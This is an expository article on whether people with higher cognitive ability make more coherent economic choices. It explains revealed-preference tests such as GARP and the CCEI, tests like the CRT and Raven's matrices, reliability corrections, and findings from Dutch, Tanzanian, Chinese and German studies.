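# Cognitive ability and the coherence of human preferences

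## What coherent preferences and cognitive ability are, and how each is measured

Researchers studying cognitive ability and the coherence of preferences ask whether more intelligent or more reflective people make more coherent choices. Economists supply a mathematical account of consistent choice, and psychologists supply intelligence tests and a long list of errors that people make when they judge odds or weigh options. The two lines of work long had little contact. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, observed that studies of risk-taking, patience and related topics rarely considered intelligence.

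A person's preferences are coherent to the degree that her choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. If people with higher cognitive ability choose differently from others, they may be making fewer mistakes or they may want different things, so the difference alone does not show that their preferences are more coherent.

### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison between two options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee thinks tea is the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions under which such comparisons form a ranking. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options, finding one better or both equally good. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, one can give each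 option a number, called its utility, so that better options get higher numbers. At this stage, utilities show only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 would do as well as 100, 7, 0, and "maximising utility" doesn't mean being selfish or seeking pleasure.

Philosophers dispute whether a reasonable person's preferences must be complete or transitive. Completeness requires a person to be able to rank, for example, two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If preferences are only a summary of choices, they are automatically complete, since a person facing two options ends up with one of them. If they are judgments, a person may be unable to compare some options. Some philosophers argue against transitivity using cases where a different feature matters in each comparison, such as speed for one pair of cars, safety for the next and beauty for the last.

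The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, she swaps it for B, swaps B for A, then pays a few cents to swap A for C. She has C again but less money, and she approved of every trade. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of standard decision theory with arguments of this kind, and argues against the natural reply that she could resolve beforehand not to make the full series of trades.

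### Testing for a consistent ranking

Researchers cannot observe a person's ranking of goods directly, so they infer it from what she buys. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, she reveals that she strictly prefers the one she bought, assuming she would rather have more than less. If her choices show that she likes bundle A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, researchers infer that she likes A at least as much as C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that when a chain of choices like this ranks one bundle at least as high as another, no other choice reveals a strict preference for the second over the first.

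The GARP test is based on a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a set of purchases satisfies GARP, meaning it contains no cycle with a strict preference in it, if and only if it could have come from someone maximising a continuous and increasing utility function.

A small example shows the test at work. A person has 10 to spend on bread and coffee, and faces two sets of prices.

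| Prices (bread, coffee) | Bundle chosen (bread, coffee) | Cost of the chosen bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

At the first prices, she chose 2 loaves and 4 coffees when she could have bought 4 loaves and 2 coffees for 8 and had 2 left over, so she strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2). By the same arithmetic, her choice at the second prices means she strictly prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), and no ranking fits both choices. Choosing (4, 3) at the first prices and (3, 4) at the second would have been consistent, because each of those bundles costs 11 at the prices where she chose the other, and she had only 10 to spend.

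GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so someone who violates it once by a few cents fails. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. The researcher shrinks every budget to a fraction *e* of its size, and counts the chosen bundle as preferred to another only if the shrunken budget could still buy the other. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which the choices satisfy GARP. In the example, any *e* above 0.8 leaves more than 8 to spend, so each bundle is still strictly preferred to the other. At exactly 0.8, each shrunken budget only just covers the bundle she passed over, so her choices are consistent with indifference between the two, and her CCEI is 0.8. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets the shortfall from 1 as the share of income that the consumer may be wasting, here 20 percent.

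The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest subset of a person's choices that is consistent with GARP. In the example it is one choice out of two. The two measures can differ widely. If someone makes 25 choices and only the pair above conflict, her CCEI is still 0.8, because a single bad conflict determines the score, while the Houtman-Maks index counts 24 of her 25 choices as consistent. Varian points out that the Houtman-Maks index has the opposite fault, because it excludes a choice that violates GARP slightly just as it excludes one that violates it severely.

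A CCEI of 0.8 does not mean "80 percent rational", because even random choices can score well above zero. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry had a computer pick at random from 11 menus of crisps and juice, and it averaged about 0.65. By comparison, Varian computed the index for 38 long-term hospital patients who bought goods with tokens over seven weeks while the experimenters doubled and halved prices. Twenty-nine of them never violated GARP, and the lowest score was 0.81. Scores also depend on the menus, because someone choosing from a few budgets that barely cross has little chance to contradict herself.

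Another weakness of purchases spread over weeks is that a clash may only show that tastes changed in between. Experimenters now usually present all the budgets in one sitting and pay out the choice from one of them, picked at random, so that every choice counts and none affects the next.

A person can pass GARP with choices that seem unreasonable. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) describes someone who divides points between two accounts, knowing that a coin flip will decide which account pays. If she always puts everything into the same account, she is perfectly consistent and her CCEI is 1. But on many budgets she is buying the more expensive account when the cheaper one offers the same chance of a bigger prize, and it is hard to see any attitude to risk that would justify that. People can also pass GARP deliberately. When Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their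 menus on economics faculty and graduate students, most picked extreme bundles because they knew this would keep them consistent. They said afterwards that getting the snacks they liked had come second.

### Expected utility, and keeping to a plan

GARP covers only the ranking of options, but choices under risk allow a more demanding test. Expected utility theory holds that people should rank gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability, so a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and *y* otherwise is worth *p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)*.

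This requires utilities that show how far apart options are as well as their order, and gambles can measure those gaps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Suppose she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

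John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person whose preferences meet certain axioms behaves as if she maximised expected utility. The axioms include completeness, transitivity and continuity. As *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* defines continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The most contested axiom is independence. It requires that someone who prefers Rome to Oslo also prefer a 10 percent chance of Rome to a 10 percent chance of Oslo, when the other 90 percent is the same in both gambles. As Choi and colleagues stress, a person can pass GARP and still fail independence, so a high CCEI is no evidence that she maximises expected utility.

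Another test of coherence is whether people keep to their own plans over time. Suppose a man prefers $100 in eleven years to $60 in ten. Ten years later, when the choice is between $60 today and $100 in a year, he takes the $60. If he has learned nothing new and his circumstances are the same, only the nearness of the rewards has changed, and his later choice conflicts with his earlier preference. A test such as GARP, run on a single day, would not detect this, because his ranking at each moment may be transitive.

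A person can be very cautious or impatient and still pass all of these tests. For someone whose utility for money is the square root of the amount, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of half of 10, or 5, the same as a sure $25. She will therefore take a sure $26 over the gamble, even though the gamble pays $50 on average, and her choice satisfies every axiom. Someone who halves the value of a reward for each year of waiting is extremely impatient, but his impatience will never make him reverse a plan. He prefers $60 now to $100 in a year, and he also prefers $60 in ten years to $100 in eleven.

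People may also have good reasons to be impatient. Frederick notes that the person who promised the money may default, inflation may reduce its value, interest rates may rise, or the recipient may expect to be richer by then and need it less. He thinks such reasons could justify even choosing $9 now over $100 in ten years, which implies a discount rate of 27 percent a year. As for caution, Choi and colleagues measured risk-taking and consistency in the same Dutch adults and found them almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.113.

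### Tests of cognitive ability

In this research, cognitive ability means what intelligence tests measure in common, which psychologists call the general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look quite different. Among Frederick's respondents, mostly American students, SAT scores had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the ACT, another college entrance examination, and 0.49 with scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test that employers use. Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and procedures a person has learned, which vocabulary tests measure.

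Economists have mostly measured cognitive ability with two short tests, according to *Intelligence in Experimental Economics* (Sofianos, 2024). One is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid intelligence. Each item is a grid of geometric patterns with the bottom-right piece missing, and the test-taker works out the rule behind the grid and picks the piece that completes it. The items need no reading, so the test is convenient for children and for comparisons across languages.

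The other is Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, which has three problems. In the best known, someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 altogether, the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball, and the respondent has to work out what the ball cost. The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Frederick found that even people who answered correctly had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, while no one had crossed out 5 cents and answered 10. Of 3,428 respondents, a third solved none of the problems and 17 percent solved all three. Frederick designed the test to measure the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind, but researchers dispute whether it measures that or simply skill with numbers.

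The two tests are far from interchangeable. In *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024) gave matrix problems and reflection problems to 686 Danish children and 2,332 Danish adults. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.32 among the children and 0.30 among the adults. A study using one test may therefore find a link between "intelligence" and choice that a study using the other does not, without either being wrong.

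### How to read a correlation

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 means a share of 9 percent. If scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, about 60 people in 100 fall on the same side of the average on both, compared with 50 by chance. This is a real tendency, but a poor guide to how any one person will score. In the Danish age groups, the actual number on the same side of the average for both measures ranged from 53 to 65 in 100.

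Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people; researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. Random error in either measure blurs the relation between the two, and the standard correction is:

true *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

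For adults, Willadsen and colleagues cite retest reliabilities of 0.76 for a short matrix test and 0.806 for the CRT. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.30 between the tests by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, about 0.78, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.38. Measurement error therefore lowers the observed correlation, but even without it the two tests would measure largely different things.

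The correction matters more for measures of choice, which may rest on only a few decisions. If a consistency score had a reliability of 0.4 and an intelligence test 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true one of about 0.35. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but a bored or distracted participant may do badly on both, which raises the observed correlation. Reliability also depends on the gap between sittings. For children's matrix scores, Willadsen and colleagues report figures ranging from 0.89 after a week to 0.50 after two years. A sample of students at selective universities leaves out most of the range of ability, so differences within it probably understate those in the population, as Frederick says of his own data.

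### Less noise, different tastes or better-ordered preferences

Even if a correlation between ability and choice survives all this, it has three competing explanations. People with higher ability may have the same preferences as everyone else but act on them with less decision noise, meaning random error that makes a person choose differently in identical problems. They may have different tastes, such as being more patient or more willing to take risks, without being more consistent. Or their preferences may be more coherent, so that even without random error they would violate transitivity, independence or their own plans less often.

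Each reading implies a different pattern of choices. If choices are noisy, people should answer differently when they face the same problem twice. If the groups differ in tastes, both should pass the tests of coherence, each with its own stable pattern. If preferences are badly ordered, people should repeatedly commit the same kind of violation in the same direction.

Random errors can be mistaken for preferences. Many experiments measure attitudes to risk with a price list, a table of paired options in which one option improves row by row, so that the row where a person switches reveals her preference. Willadsen and colleagues explain that if someone indifferent to risk would switch near the top of the list, there is more room to err downwards than upwards, so careless people appear cautious. If that switching point is near the bottom, the same carelessness makes them appear willing to take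 risks.

One of Frederick's results shows how much the interpretation of people's choices can matter. He offered people a sure $500 or a 15 percent chance of $1,000,000, and gave them an eight-item version of the CRT. The gamble was chosen by 25 percent of those who missed all eight problems and 82 percent of those who solved them all. Random error alone cannot explain this difference, because it pushes choices towards an even split, and 75 percent of the low scorers took the $500. Taste could explain it, but only if the low scorers had strange tastes. Under expected utility, a person who takes the $500 must value a gain of $1,000,000 less than seven times as much as a gain of $500. Frederick finds it very unlikely that low scorers value money in that way, and concludes that the $500 is the wrong answer.

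Frederick does not think people should always copy the choices of those with higher cognitive ability. It seems prudent to him to imitate a brilliant neighbour's choice of mortgage, but he considers Einstein's preference for apples over oranges irrelevant to anyone else's. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Frederick quotes for the opposing view, denies that people with high test scores should set the norm at all. If the question is whether people choose well between $500 and a chance of a million dollars, I think Frederick has the stronger argument. But his argument is about what people can plausibly want, not whether their preferences are coherent. Someone who takes the $500 has broken no axiom, since a single choice cannot contradict itself. We would need to see her other choices to tell whether her preferences are incoherent.

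## Whether abler people choose more consistently in budget experiments

Choi and colleagues ran their budget experiment online with 1,182 Dutch adults, recruited at random from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant saw 25 budget lines on a graph, one at a time, and clicked a spot on each line to divide points between two accounts. The computer drew the lines at random, so adding a point to the first account might mean giving up two points in the second on one line and half a point on the next. At the end, the computer picked one round and, with equal probability, one of the two accounts, and paid the participant 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

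The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the contradictions. An earlier group of 93 Berkeley students and staff averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budget lines and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch adults, less educated people scored 2.6 percentage points lower than more educated people, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. Women scored 2.4 points lower than men. The largest gap, 5.1 points, was between older and younger people.

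These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. The paper's estimates for household wealth imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 in the CCEI, so the education gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Education is also a rough stand-in for ability, since schooling might teach people to choose consistently.

### Choices that are consistent but dominated

Someone who always puts everything into the same account passes GARP because she chooses as if only the points in that account had value. Suppose her whole budget buys either 50 points in account A or 100 in account B. If she always picks A, she gets an even chance of 50 points or nothing, when B would have given her an even chance of 100 or nothing.

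The second gamble first-order stochastically dominates the first, which means that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and is higher for some amounts. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the dominant gamble, whatever her attitude to risk, so Choi and colleagues treat choosing the other one as an error rather than a matter of taste.

To detect such errors, they used the fact that the two accounts were equally likely to pay. For a person who cares only about amounts and odds, 50 points in A is the same gamble as 50 points in B. They therefore added an imaginary choice for each of a participant's 25 real ones, swapping A's price with B's and the points in A with the points in B, and computed the CCEI for all 50 choices together. In the example, the real choice is 50 points in A when 50 points in B would have cost half as much, and the imaginary choice is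 50 points in B when 50 points in A would have cost half as much. These choices contradict each other and together have a CCEI of only 0.5.

The average score was 0.881 for the real choices alone and 0.733 for the combined choices. People who always picked the same account explain little of this gap, since only 29 of the 1,182 participants came close to doing so. Anyone who puts fewer points into the cheaper account even once makes a choice that contradicts its mirror image. The combined score can never exceed the score on the real choices, so some fall was likely, but a fall this large suggests that many people who choose fairly consistently also make dominated choices. Even someone who passed both tests would not necessarily maximise expected utility, which is a stricter standard.

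### Wealth and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Choi and colleagues tested whether consistency in a computer experiment was related to decisions that matter outside it. They compared the CCEI of the person who managed each household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Their main comparison covered 517 households and controlled for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Households whose financial manager scored one standard deviation higher had 18 percent more wealth, and the estimate ranged from 15 to 19 percent across different versions of the analysis.

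The estimate is imprecise. Its p-value, the chance of seeing a relation at least this strong if there were none, was 0.017, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 33 percent. However, the estimate changed little when the researchers controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. Households with consistent managers were also more likely to own their home, which Dutch tax law rewards heavily.

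Choi and colleagues conclude that the CCEI measures a general ability to make decisions. The data also fit other explanations, such as richer people getting more practice at weighing one asset against another. But if the relation existed only because better-paid or better-educated people do well at everything, it should have weakened more when the researchers controlled for income and education.

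The researchers also had CRT scores for 467 participants, and these correlated with the CCEI at 0.193. At that strength, the two scores share under 4 percent of their variation, and about 56 people in 100 would fall on the same side of the average on both. The panel had also taken a short version of Raven's matrices, but they dropped it because people's scores hardly differed. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.22 that Burks and colleagues found in 2009 between IQ and consistent answers to price lists.

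The correlation is too low for the CRT to replace the CCEI. Each additional CRT problem the financial manager solved was associated with about 12 percent more household wealth, though this estimate was less certain. When the researchers included both scores in the same analysis, the relation between CCEI and wealth weakened only somewhat. They also distinguish the two measures in principle, because someone who does well on an intelligence test may be richer from earning more or knowing more about investments, without being any better at choosing what she wants. Everyone in the budget experiment had the same information and faced the same kinds of budgets, so differences in consistency are harder to explain by earnings or investment knowledge.

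A low CCEI doesn't show why someone's choices were inconsistent. Choi and colleagues mention several possible causes, including slips of the mouse, miscalculations, rules of thumb that fail on some budgets, and preferences that shift during the session. They found that consistency was almost unrelated to the time people took (a correlation of −0.075), so the inconsistent participants were not simply the ones who rushed.

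### Students in the United States and Tanzania

If consistency and test scores measured the same thing, groups that differ widely on one should differ widely on the other. In *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023) compared students at elite universities in the United States and Africa. The African students were Tanzanian, according to the Norwegian School of Economics announcement *New Research Sheds Light on Economic Rationality Among Future Elites* (2023). The researchers tested whether the students' choices fitted any preference ranking, whether they respected stochastic dominance and whether they fitted expected utility.

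Most students in both countries came close to maximising some utility function. The Americans' choices were substantially more consistent, but Cappelen and colleagues found a much larger gap between the groups on a standard test of cognitive ability. An earlier working paper, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), compared students from a top American university and the University of Dar es Salaam. It reports very small or no significant differences in consistency, but again a much larger gap on an IQ test. In both studies, judging by test scores would exaggerate the difference in consistency.

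The students' pay depended on their budget choices but not on their cognitive test scores. Some of the larger gap in test scores may therefore reflect effort or familiarity with such tests rather than ability. Comparing two countries also cannot show whether the abler students within each country were more consistent. But the comparison is a good reason not to use average test scores to measure how rationally a population makes economic decisions, as some research on economic growth has done.

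### Who becomes consistent with practice

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, used repeated menus of lotteries instead of budget lines. Their 308 participants, most of them students in St Andrews and Bonn, chose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, for a total of 75 decisions. Prizes went up to 24 pounds or euros. Participants got no feedback, and one decision counted for real money. They could also put off a decision, which cost them 50 pence or cents if that menu was the one that counted.

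In the first round of 15 menus, 34 percent of participants made choices that fitted a single strict ranking. By the fifth round 57.5 percent did, and the share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24 to 40 percent, although participants received no new information between rounds. Time per decision fell from 21 seconds in the first round to 8 in the last.

Afterwards, the participants took a cognitive test of 16 questions, four each on verbal reasoning, letter and number series, matrices and rotating shapes. For each person, the researchers counted how many menus conflicted with the best-fitting ranking. If someone switched between two lotteries in different rounds, the researchers allowed that the person might be indifferent between them. This count correlated at −0.12 with the test score, so abler people were slightly more consistent. The correlation was strongest for verbal reasoning,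 at −0.17, and was not statistically significant for matrices or rotation. But the verbal questions were easy, with most people getting about nine in ten right, and a wrong answer may reflect inattention as much as lower ability.

Learning was also associated with ability. The 78 people whose choices were inconsistent at first but fitted a ranking by the last round answered 63 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for the 117 who never became consistent. The 113 who had been consistent from the first round, or across all five, also scored 63 percent. These differences amount to less than one question out of 16. Dohmen and Gerasimou rightly call this analysis exploratory, because they compared the groups on eight overlapping versions of the test score and two standards of rationality. Of the 32 comparisons, seven had a p-value below 0.05.

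Their data are more informative about the kind of inconsistency people show. When the researchers pooled the five rounds, about half the participants violated transitivity at least once, but none repeated the same cycle of lotteries in every round, as someone with intransitive preferences should. When people had chosen differently in the first and last rounds, the researchers showed them the pair again without saying which option they had chosen when, and 71 percent of the answers favoured the later choice. This suggests that people were making errors or still settling on what they wanted, rather than acting on stable but intransitive preferences.

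Settling on a rule of thumb could have the same result, though. In this experiment, a person who always took the lottery least likely to pay nothing, and broke ties by the size of the top prize, would have passed every test of consistency, including the tests for expected utility. Such a person would appear averse to risk, and 52 of the 53 people who fitted expected utility across all 75 decisions were risk-averse. Some of the learning may therefore have been finding an easy rule rather than working out one's preferences.

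### How reliable the scores are

A correlation of 0.193 or 0.12 might be low because ability has little to do with consistency, or because a couple of dozen choices are a poor measure of a person's consistency. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined the second possibility in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*. They ran three online studies, in which people divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend, and reanalysed five published datasets, including the Dutch one. The studies and datasets together had more than 1,600 participants.

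When a dataset contained repeated tests, the researchers compared each person's scores across tests. When it contained only one, they split each person's choices into two halves and compared the scores of the halves. By the convention they followed, a reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and a measure should have a reliability of at least 0.75 to be useful for telling individuals apart. No dataset reached 0.75 on either index.

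| People | Comparison | Reliability of the CCEI | Reliability of the Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults (Choi and colleagues) | Two halves of one test | 0.503 | 0.158 |
| Berkeley students and staff | Two halves of one test | 0.256 | 0.442 |
| 148 online participants, choosing on a graph | Two tests in one session | 0.515 | 0.505 |
| 97 of the same participants | Two tests five months apart | 0.511 | 0.526 |

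How the choices appeared on screen mattered too. The 148 participants made the same kind of decision on a graph, with a slider and from a list of bundles. Their CCEI scores on the three displays correlated at only about 0.4.

Reliability can be low because each person's scores vary between tests, because different people score nearly alike, or both. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mostly to people scoring alike. In tests with at least 20 choices, a person's repeated scores were fairly close together, but so were different people's scores. The group average predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's previous score did. Participants' accounts of how they chose help explain why their scores were so similar. In the study of 148 people, 43 percent said they tried to split the money fairly and 29 percent said they tried to make the total as large as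 possible. Anyone who follows either rule exactly gets a perfect CCEI.

After two blocks of 40 choices, the researchers also showed 97 participants ten randomly selected choices from each block again and let them keep or change each one. If careless slips were making the scores unreliable, removing some should have made people more consistent and their two scores more alike. But the average CCEI fell slightly, by 0.025 in one block and 0.013 in the other, and reliability fell from 0.522 to 0.443. This is weaker evidence against slips than it seems, because a violation of GARP takes at least two choices and people reconsidered only a quarter of theirs, so they may not have seen the mistaken choice again. Nitsch and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Breig and Feldman did find more consistency after revision, and they do not rule out that a better procedure would work.

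The finding of low measurement error also leaves out the Dutch data, where each half had only about 12 choices. Dutch adults differed from one another a good deal, and their scores probably also contain a fair amount of error, so the correlation of 0.193 is worth correcting for unreliability.

The split-half figure needs adjusting first. A reliability of 0.503 describes a test of about 12 choices, but Choi and colleagues based each CCEI on all 25, and longer tests are more reliable. The standard adjustment for doubling the length of a test, the Spearman-Brown formula, is:

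full-length reliability = 2 × 0.503 ÷ (1 + 0.503) ≈ 0.67

For the CRT, one can use the retest reliability of 0.806 that Willadsen and colleagues cite. The corrected correlation between consistency and the CRT is then:

0.193 ÷ √(0.67 × 0.806) ≈ 0.26

Without the adjustment for length, the corrected correlation would have been 0.30, which is too high. Uncertainty about the split-half figure matters little, since either end of its confidence interval gives a value between 0.25 and 0.28. The sample size matters more, because with 467 people the observed correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28, and the corrected one from about 0.14 to 0.38.

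The Spearman-Brown formula was also designed for scores that are sums of item scores, but the CCEI depends on the worst conflict among a person's choices. Neither half contains the conflicts between a choice in one half and a choice in the other. The figure of 0.26 is therefore approximate, but correcting the correlation of 0.193 with any reasonable estimate of reliability would not make it strong. At 0.26, the CRT and the CCEI would share only about 7 percent of their variation.

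Unreliable scores are a bigger problem for small studies. Researchers need about 210 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.193, and about 540 for a correlation of 0.12. We learn very little from a budget experiment with 60 students that finds no relation between intelligence and consistency.

### Consistency in the supermarket

Choi and colleagues' interpretation of the wealth result is right only if people carry consistency from one kind of decision to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of what each person bought over 24 months, and treated each month's purchases of meat and vegetables as a choice from a budget. They then invited 1,055 of these customers to a 22-decision budget experiment like the Dutch one.

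On average, the customers were about equally consistent in both settings, with a CCEI of 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop. But the correlation between a customer's consistency in the experiment and in the shop was close to zero, and three other indices gave the same result.

Poor measurement partly explains the weak correlation between the supermarket and experimental scores. When Chen and colleagues compared customers' supermarket scores from two separate two-year periods, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19. If the supermarket score has a reliability of 0.15 and the experimental score 0.6, even a perfect relation between the underlying traits would produce a correlation of about 0.3. The observed correlation was well below that, so measurement error alone probably can't explain it.

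A shopper's score also depends on changes in her tastes, and customers leaned towards vegetables in spring. A statistical test of whether choices are distinguishable from random ones classified 77 percent of customers as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment, but only 23 percent in the shop.

Consistency did carry over between tasks within the laboratory. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their consistency scores correlated at 0.41 between the risky and social tasks, 0.31 between the risky and food tasks, and 0.25 between the social and food tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect this was partly because people reused the same rules of thumb on similar-looking screens. Of those who kept to the middle options in the risky task when prices were similar, 45 percent also did so in the social task,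 compared with 20 percent of the others.

These findings weaken the case that the Dutch wealth result reflects one all-purpose skill. They don't refute the result itself, because managing a household's savings may be more like dividing money between accounts than like buying pork and cabbage.

Chen and colleagues also gave the 1,055 customers seven items from Raven's matrices. The number solved did not significantly predict customers' CCEI in the experiment. Each additional item solved was associated with a CCEI 0.003 higher, with a standard error of 0.002, so a small relation remains possible. Ability did predict how well people avoided dominated choices, with each additional item associated with a score 0.013 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues report that Cappelen and colleagues had found something similar. This pattern makes sense if reasoning ability helps people notice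 that the cheaper account is the better buy when the odds are equal, because choices can satisfy GARP without favoring that account.

In the supermarket, matrix scores were unrelated to consistency. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent, and five more shopping days a month went with a CCEI about 0.012 higher.

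## Risk aversion and cognitive ability, as a matter of taste or of error

Economic models usually treat a person's intelligence and attitude to risk as unrelated. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, tested this assumption on a representative sample of 1,012 adults in Germany. Interviewers visited them at home and gave them two 90-second tests. In one, they matched digits to unfamiliar symbols as fast as they could, and in the other they named as many animals as possible. The researchers combined the two scores into one measure of ability.

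About half the participants then completed a price list with 20 rows. Each row offered a choice between the same lottery, an even chance of €300 or nothing, and a sure amount that rose from €0 in the first row to €190 in the last. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of being paid the outcome of one row. The row where a participant switches from the lottery to the sure amount shows roughly what the lottery is worth to her. The lottery pays €150 on average, so someone who prefers a smaller sure amount is risk-averse. By this measure, 78 percent of participants were risk-averse, and the median participant valued the lottery at €80.

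People with lower test scores were more risk-averse, with a correlation of −0.233 between ability and risk aversion. Guessing from a person's test score whether they were more or less risk-averse than average would be right about 57 times in 100. For the median participant, a test score one standard deviation higher was associated with valuing the lottery about 15 percent more.

The other participants chose between €100 today and a larger amount in a year. The correlation between ability and impatience was −0.124, the same direction that Shamosh and Gray found in their meta-analysis of intelligence and discounting. The median participant required an annual return of nearly 30 percent to wait, and people one standard deviation higher in ability accepted about four percentage points less.

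Cognitive ability was still linked to both risk aversion and patience when Dohmen and colleagues controlled for age, sex, height, education, income and whether people could find €1,000 in an emergency, but the link with risk aversion became smaller and was significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers also considered whether participants with higher ability only appeared to be more patient. Someone who wants money now can still do well by accepting the later payment, with its high return, and borrowing elsewhere at a lower rate. About 37 percent of participants said they had thought about market interest rates, and they made more patient choices and tended to have higher scores. After controlling for this, the link between ability and patience remained but was less certain, with a p-value of 0.07.

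### Truckers and Chilean students

Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,000 trainee truck drivers. Those with better cognitive skills were more patient over both short and long periods, and more willing to take what the researchers call calculated risks. But they were not more willing to take every kind of risk. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) collects correlations from many such experiments. For the truckers, the correlation between ability and risk aversion was −0.15 when they could only win money from the gambles, but +0.15 when they could also lose it.

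Truckers with higher cognitive ability also gave more consistent answers to the price lists, and Choi and colleagues cite this correlation of about 0.22. The usual sign of inconsistency on a price list is switching more than once. If someone chooses a sure €100 over a lottery, then chooses the same lottery over a sure €120, she cannot be following a single ranking in which more money is better.

Dohmen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro with Chilean high school students. Those with higher scores on a standardised test were more patient and closer to risk neutrality, which means ranking gambles by their average payoff alone. A short calculation task showed that nearly all the students could do the arithmetic this requires, though the low scorers may have been less likely to try it when choosing between gambles. Lilleholt's data include three studies by Benjamin's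 team. The first has a correlation of −0.29 between ability and risk aversion, but with a confidence interval from −0.50 to −0.08, and the other two have correlations of −0.12 and zero.

### How random errors can look like caution

Suppose a participant in the German experiment had ignored the amounts and flipped a coin in every row. He would have taken the sure amount in about 10 of the 20 rows. A researcher who counts sure choices would treat him like someone who switched once, to the sure amount at €100, and conclude that he values the lottery at €100. He would look clearly risk-averse, because a risk-neutral person would take the sure amount in only four or five rows. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) use the same price list to illustrate this problem in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*.

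Few people choose entirely at random, but a little randomness has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a person flips a coin in a fraction *e* of the rows and otherwise follows her preferences, then on average:

apparent value = (1 − *e*) × true value + *e* × value in the middle of the list

On the German list the middle value is €100. A person who values the lottery at €150 but flips a coin in a fifth of the rows will appear to value it at 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100, or €140. If the researcher raises the sure amounts so that the middle value is above €150, the same coin flips will make the person appear to like risk.

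| Sure amounts on the list | Rows where the lottery pays more on average | Apparent value for a coin-flipper | Apparent value if the true value is €150 and *e* is 0.2 | Apparent value if the true value is €120 and *e* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 to €190 | 15 of 20 | €100 | €140 | €116 |
| €50 to €240 | 10 of 20 | €150 | €150 | €126 |
| €110 to €300 | 4 of 20 | €210 | €162 | €138 |

If people with lower ability make more random errors, the first list will make them look more risk-averse than they are, and the last list will make them look less risk-averse. An experimenter could therefore find a positive or a negative correlation between ability and risk aversion even if risk preferences did not differ with ability.

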